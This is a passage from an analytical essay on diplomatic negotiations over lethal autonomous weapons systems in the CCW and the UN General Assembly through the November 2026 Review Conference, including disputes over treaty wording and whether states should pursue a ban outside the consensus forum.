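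Yu (2026), in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, relays a report, based on anonymous sources, that American and Russian diplomats rewrote the text in the last 15 hours and deleted the words "predictable and reliable". Human Rights Watch also names the two countries as responsible. Other countries objected to the wording too. Oh recounts that in the open sessions Russia, India and Israel all complained that terms like "explainability" and "traceability" were unclear. A representative of the University of Nottingham replied the next day with definitions. Traceability, for example, means recording and preserving a system's inputs, outputs and behaviour so that people can reconstruct them. Türkiye objected that absolute predictability was unrealistic for systems that learn, and Pakistan answered that nobody was asking for that.

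Israel and the United States objected to the paragraph banning weapons with unforeseeable effects, but their reasons conflicted. Israel argued that it went beyond existing law, which requires a reasonable effort to estimate the harm from the information available before an attack but does not require foreseeing everything the weapon will do. The United States argued that it was redundant, because another paragraph already required states to use LAWS lawfully. A paragraph that went beyond existing law would not have been redundant, and keeping a redundant one would have done no harm. Austria said that the paragraph had long been in the text without any objection and fully reflected existing law.

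Another dispute was about word order. The June draft required "human judgement and control", but the adopted report has "control and human judgement". Pakistan had explained in 2025 that judgement means deciding whether a target is lawful, whether the harm to civilians would be excessive, and whether the attacker has taken feasible precautions. Control means the power to carry out those decisions by starting an attack, stopping it or changing its target. In the new order, "human" no longer clearly applies to "control", and Pakistan, Portugal and others objected that control could be something the machine does without people. On that reading, software that keeps a loitering munition inside its five-kilometre square would count as control.

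The changes affected both halves of Sato's distinction. The December draft required states to take the rules into account in the "design, development, and use" of LAWS. Human Rights Watch reports that the final version does not mention design or development. Some of the substance remains. The United Nations transcript of the chair's summary mentions measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life, and the report still covers legal reviews. For operation, the final version still requires control and human judgement and includes some measures to implement this requirement, but it omits the limit on the number of attacks.

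Türkiye also gave its own answer to the question Sato had asked in 2018. Before the group adopted the report, the Turkish delegate said for the record that "control and human judgement" should not be read as requiring constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. The chair asked whether anyone else wanted to comment on the matter, and nobody did.

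## Why there is no treaty, and what a consensus forum can achieve

In his March 2019 outline, Sato put the words "disarmament" and "humanitarian" side by side in quotation marks, under a line about the problems of discussing LAWS within humanitarian law. He didn't explain them, but the words stand for two ways of limiting war. Disarmament limits which weapons a state may possess, while humanitarian law limits how it may fight with the ones it has.

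The CCW is mostly humanitarian law. Its Protocol IV bans using or transferring blinding lasers, but not stockpiling them. The 1997 landmine treaty also requires its members to stop producing antipersonnel mines and destroy their stocks. *The Ottawa Convention on Landmines in Two Perspectives* (Hayashi, 2006) therefore treats it as both humanitarian law and disarmament.

Governments weigh the two kinds of rule differently. A rule against blinding soldiers restricts every army about equally, and most generals think they can win without blinding anyone. How much a state loses by giving up a weapon depends on whether its rival gives it up too, so disarmament talks tend to focus on numbers, inspections and timetables. The CCW has no inspectors, and LAWS would be hard to inspect anyway, because a state could load the forbidden software after the inspectors had left.

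The delegates knew they faced both problems. The GGE's 2018 report ended with options for dealing with "humanitarian and international security challenges" together, as Fukui showed at the conference where Sato presented his outline. The options were a binding instrument, a political declaration, more work on how existing law applies, and no new legal measures. Eight years later governments were still arguing over much the same four options. Meanwhile, the disarmament part of the talks had shrunk, because the GGE had dropped the commitment not to make or stockpile unlawful LAWS, and most of what remained was about use.

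### Opposition to a ban and the technology gap

Sato did not name the states that openly opposed a ban in 2015, but Britain was one. That April its Foreign Office said it saw no need for a prohibition, because humanitarian law already regulated such weapons sufficiently. Russia and the United States have made similar arguments since. This is a respectable answer if the only question is how armies fight, but it does not address the fear that rivals will race to build the weapons.

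Sato next lists the technology gap, under national security policies. The positions of India and Pakistan are consistent with the idea that the leaders in the field have the most to lose from a ban. Pakistan has called for a ban since 2013, while India, which has the larger arms industry, thinks a treaty is premature.

Other cases fit less well. Cheap drones that need no pilot appeal to countries like Ukraine that have fewer soldiers than a neighbour. Japan has mixed interests too. Kaneko quotes official plans in which Japan promises to take an active part in making rules on LAWS and also calls for stronger unmanned forces. A government in that position may support rules on use but be unwilling to give up the technology.

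### From the 2021 Review Conference to the rolling text

After the eleven guiding principles of 2019, supporters of a treaty hoped that the Sixth Review Conference, in December 2021, would turn the discussions into negotiations. The United States proposed a non-binding code of conduct instead. Russia considered existing law sufficient, and India again called a treaty premature. The conference ended without a mandate to negotiate and gave the GGE another year to consider proposals.

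Russia invaded Ukraine two weeks before the group was due to meet again. At the session of 7 to 11 March 2022, Russia complained about travel restrictions on its delegation and would not approve the agenda, and the other delegations carried on informally. Iwamoto lists three rounds of online meetings that spring and early summer. The group held its second session in late July and adopted a report on the last day. Adopting any report that year counts in the forum's favour, though the report did not bring a treaty much closer.

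In November 2023 the CCW members agreed on a new mandate, which ran until 2026. The United Nations' *Provisional agenda* (2026) quotes the group's task, which was to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". An instrument could be a treaty or a political declaration, and elements are only parts of one. This vagueness was useful because it let governments that opposed a treaty spend three years working on what might become the text of one. The mandate led to the rolling text of the Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch.

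By September 2025 the text was detailed enough to divide opinion about what to do next. In *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Liu (2025) called that month's session productive but saw significant remaining differences, including over the definition. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025) treats a joint statement on the last day as one of the highlights. Brazil delivered it for 42 states, a third of the CCW's members, which said they were "ready to move ahead towards negotiations" on the basis of the chair's draft (Stop Killer Robots, *Cross-regional group of states ready to start treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons*, 2025).

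The CCW's annual meeting that November did not act on this. The organisers had cut it from three days to one, and it lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*. Delegates skipped the general debate, for which Japan had submitted a working paper, and set dates for two GGE sessions in 2026.

When the first of those sessions began in March, a Reuters story carried by ThePrint quoted in den Bosch as saying that "we will be overtaken by technological developments" if states waited. By August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate, including 66 CCW members, just over half the membership. Human Rights Watch thought that even the weakened September report left options open for November.

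### The General Assembly and the 2026 target

Supporters of a treaty, frustrated with the Geneva talks, had already turned to the UN General Assembly in New York. In October 2023 Secretary-General António Guterres and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross urged governments to conclude a binding instrument by 2026. Austria and 43 co-sponsors then introduced the General Assembly's first resolution on LAWS (Stop Killer Robots, 2024). The Assembly adopted it on 22 December 2023 with 152 votes in favour, four against and eleven abstentions. Russia, India, Belarus and Mali voted against it, and China and Israel were among those that abstained.

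No state could veto the resolution, but it required little. Governments were to send their views to Guterres, who would summarise them. The United States voted for it, which it could do without changing its position on a treaty. Russia and India objected mainly that a second process would undermine the CCW. In 2024 Guterres delivered his summary and repeated the 2026 target, and the Assembly passed another resolution, for informal consultations open to all UN members, according to a summary by Japan's disarmament delegation in Geneva. The consultations, held in May 2025, were not negotiations either.

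The Assembly does have one advantage that bears on Sato's pair of words. A government could raise the military balance there without stretching the forum's purpose, because the 2023 resolution asked for views from security, technological and ethical perspectives as well as humanitarian and legal ones. In its November 2025 paper, Japan claimed the same breadth for the CCW, praising it as a place to examine restrictions from "security, technical, military and legal" angles. Delegates may discuss all of these, but the protocols they have produced are still mostly about how weapons are used.

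### The Seventh Review Conference

The conference opened on 16 November 2026, and Russia blocked the agenda that day. Guterres had sent a video message urging delegates to work towards a binding instrument. Global Issues' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for ‘killer robots'* (2026) reports that Türk had called the Friday before for a ban on weapons that their users could not fully understand, predict, explain and control. In September, diplomats had removed very similar terms from the GGE's report.

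More states supported a treaty than ever before. Midway through the week, Stop Killer Robots announced its count in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. If all 98 are CCW members, they make up about three quarters of the convention's 128 members. The figure is not quite comparable with the previous year's 42, since supporting a binding instrument is easier than declaring readiness to negotiate on a particular draft, but the upward trend is clear enough.

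The fullest account of what happened next comes from Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. The main proposal was to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted it within a year. Over the following days the wording went through these stages:

- By Thursday evening all the operative parts were in square brackets, the sign that someone disputes them. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".
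- On Friday afternoon the text provided for negotiations on a "framework protocol", which would mainly specify and codify existing law. Hardly anyone seemed to know what a framework protocol was.
- During the night this became a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that would presumably be a protocol, and then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements.
- At about two in the morning the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
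- By half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

Russia reportedly objected to all the words cut in that last step. Its head of delegation reportedly insisted on having no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind, though other delegates suspected a bargaining tactic. The meetings were closed, so Løvold is relaying what people said in the corridors, and he openly wants states to pursue a treaty elsewhere. His headline blames both Russia and the United States, but the detailed objections in his account of the final night are Russia's. He says only in general terms that the United States gradually weakened the text alongside Russia.

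The conference decided to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The GGE will keep drafting until 2028 and will recommend whether the result should be legally binding (日本時事新聞, *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く*, 2026). Ziegler (2026) stresses in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that diplomats could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. The Secretary-General's target of 2026 is out of reach.

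"Elaborate" may be the less important loss. In 2019, on Russia's own initiative, the General Assembly set up a committee "to elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee produced a binding treaty. This mandate, however, names only an instrument, not a convention. It is a small advance on the 2023 mandate, since the group must now produce a whole document and not just elements of one. The same governments can still refuse at the end to make the document binding.

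The bargaining went this way partly because the old mandate was running out. Without a consensus decision, the group would have had no work in 2027. Russia could accept that, but most supporters of a treaty evidently could not, so they made nearly all the concessions. A credible threat to leave would have given them more leverage, but their willingness to accept the final text suggests that many of them were not ready to leave.

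### Staying in the CCW or leaving it

The first argument for staying with the CCW is that the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel all take part in it, and they account for a large share of the work on military autonomy. A treaty without them would mostly restrain countries that were not going to build such weapons. It might even make things worse for members that border a non-member. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have all left the landmine treaty since 2025 because they feared Russia, which never joined. Countries find it hard to keep a disarmament rule that their most dangerous neighbour ignores, and this is presumably the military balance that Sato's note was about.

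People who want to stay can add that a slow agreement still has value, because a government that has argued over every word of a text, and could have blocked it, has less excuse for ignoring it later. Russia and the United States both consented to the eleven principles and the common description of LAWS that came out of this process. A walkout could also end talks with those two governments about how their own autonomous weapons should work, when at least one of their armies is reportedly using such weapons.

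Those who want to leave reply that the participation of powerful states is of little use if they take part to prevent a result. Paul Hannon, commenting under Løvold's article, wrote that the CCW had achieved nothing of substance since 1995, the year of the blinding-laser protocol. That is too harsh, because states agreed on Protocol V, on explosive remnants of war, in 2003. But neither protocol required the great powers to give up a weapon they were counting on.

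They can also point to precedents. The CCW produced only weak rules on landmines in 1996, and Canada then launched the process that led to the 1997 ban. According to Japan's Foreign Ministry, Norway and other states dissatisfied with the CCW's work on cluster munitions held their own conference in Oslo in 2007 and resolved to conclude a treaty the next year. They concluded it in 2008. Both departures followed a disappointing Review Conference, so November 2026 would be a natural time for a third.

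Fukui describes a similar pattern at the Conference on Disarmament, another Geneva body that works by consensus. It has negotiated no treaty since the nuclear test ban of 1996, while governments have gone elsewhere to make treaties on landmines, cluster munitions and the arms trade. He reports the usual criticism that the United States and other major states stayed out of those treaties, but also notes that these successes have cast doubt on the Conference's claim to be the only multilateral forum for disarmament negotiations.

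Governments combined the two approaches to adopt the Arms Trade Treaty. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on it at a UN conference in March 2013, so supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by vote within a week. States could do the same with LAWS, using the rolling text as it stood before the deletions of September 2026. But the vote would not bind Russia or the United States, and the test-ban treaty, which the Assembly adopted in 1996 after India blocked consensus, has still not entered into force.

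Supporters of an outside treaty answer that it can change the behaviour of states that never sign. Trade in antipersonnel mines nearly stopped after 1997, even among non-members, because the weapon had become disreputable. This is their best argument, but it may not apply as well to LAWS. Anyone can recognise a mine in a field, but no one can tell from a drone's wreckage whether a pilot or the software chose the target, and a government can always claim it was the pilot. A narrow category, such as weapons designed to hunt people, would be easier to stigmatise than everything the GGE's definition covers.

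After November 2026, a treaty that includes the great powers is probably no longer an option. Unless Russia and the United States change their positions by 2028, the CCW will produce a non-binding document. For states willing to join, a narrow treaty made elsewhere looks better than that, provided they also keep sending delegates to Geneva, which they are free to do. Members of the cluster-munitions treaty kept taking part in the CCW, and in 2011 some of them used the consensus rule themselves to block a weaker CCW protocol on the weapons they had already banned.

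### Sato's judgment of the forum

Sato's known texts on LAWS end in 2019, and none contains a verdict on the CCW, so what follows is inference. He saw a problem in discussing LAWS within humanitarian law, most likely because such a discussion leaves out the arms race and the technology gap. In 2014 he recommended treaties or codes of conduct, which points to a forum with many members and suggests that he would not have dismissed a non-binding result. His 2017 remark on the drawbacks of banning a technology suggests that he would not have expected the leading states to accept much more than that.

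He may also have had in mind an alternative to both the Geneva talks and a separate treaty. In 2015 he followed the question "arms race or non-proliferation?" with the word "regimes", which to his audience of export controllers meant groups of supplier states that agree on what not to sell. Such a group needs only the countries that make the technology, but its rules would preserve the gap between them and everyone else. The rules would also be hard to apply to software that civilian firms develop, and he ended his 2019 outline by asking what could work besides lists of controlled goods. Russia could still veto decisions in the main group for conventional arms, the Wassenaar Arrangement, because it is a member and the group decides by consensus.
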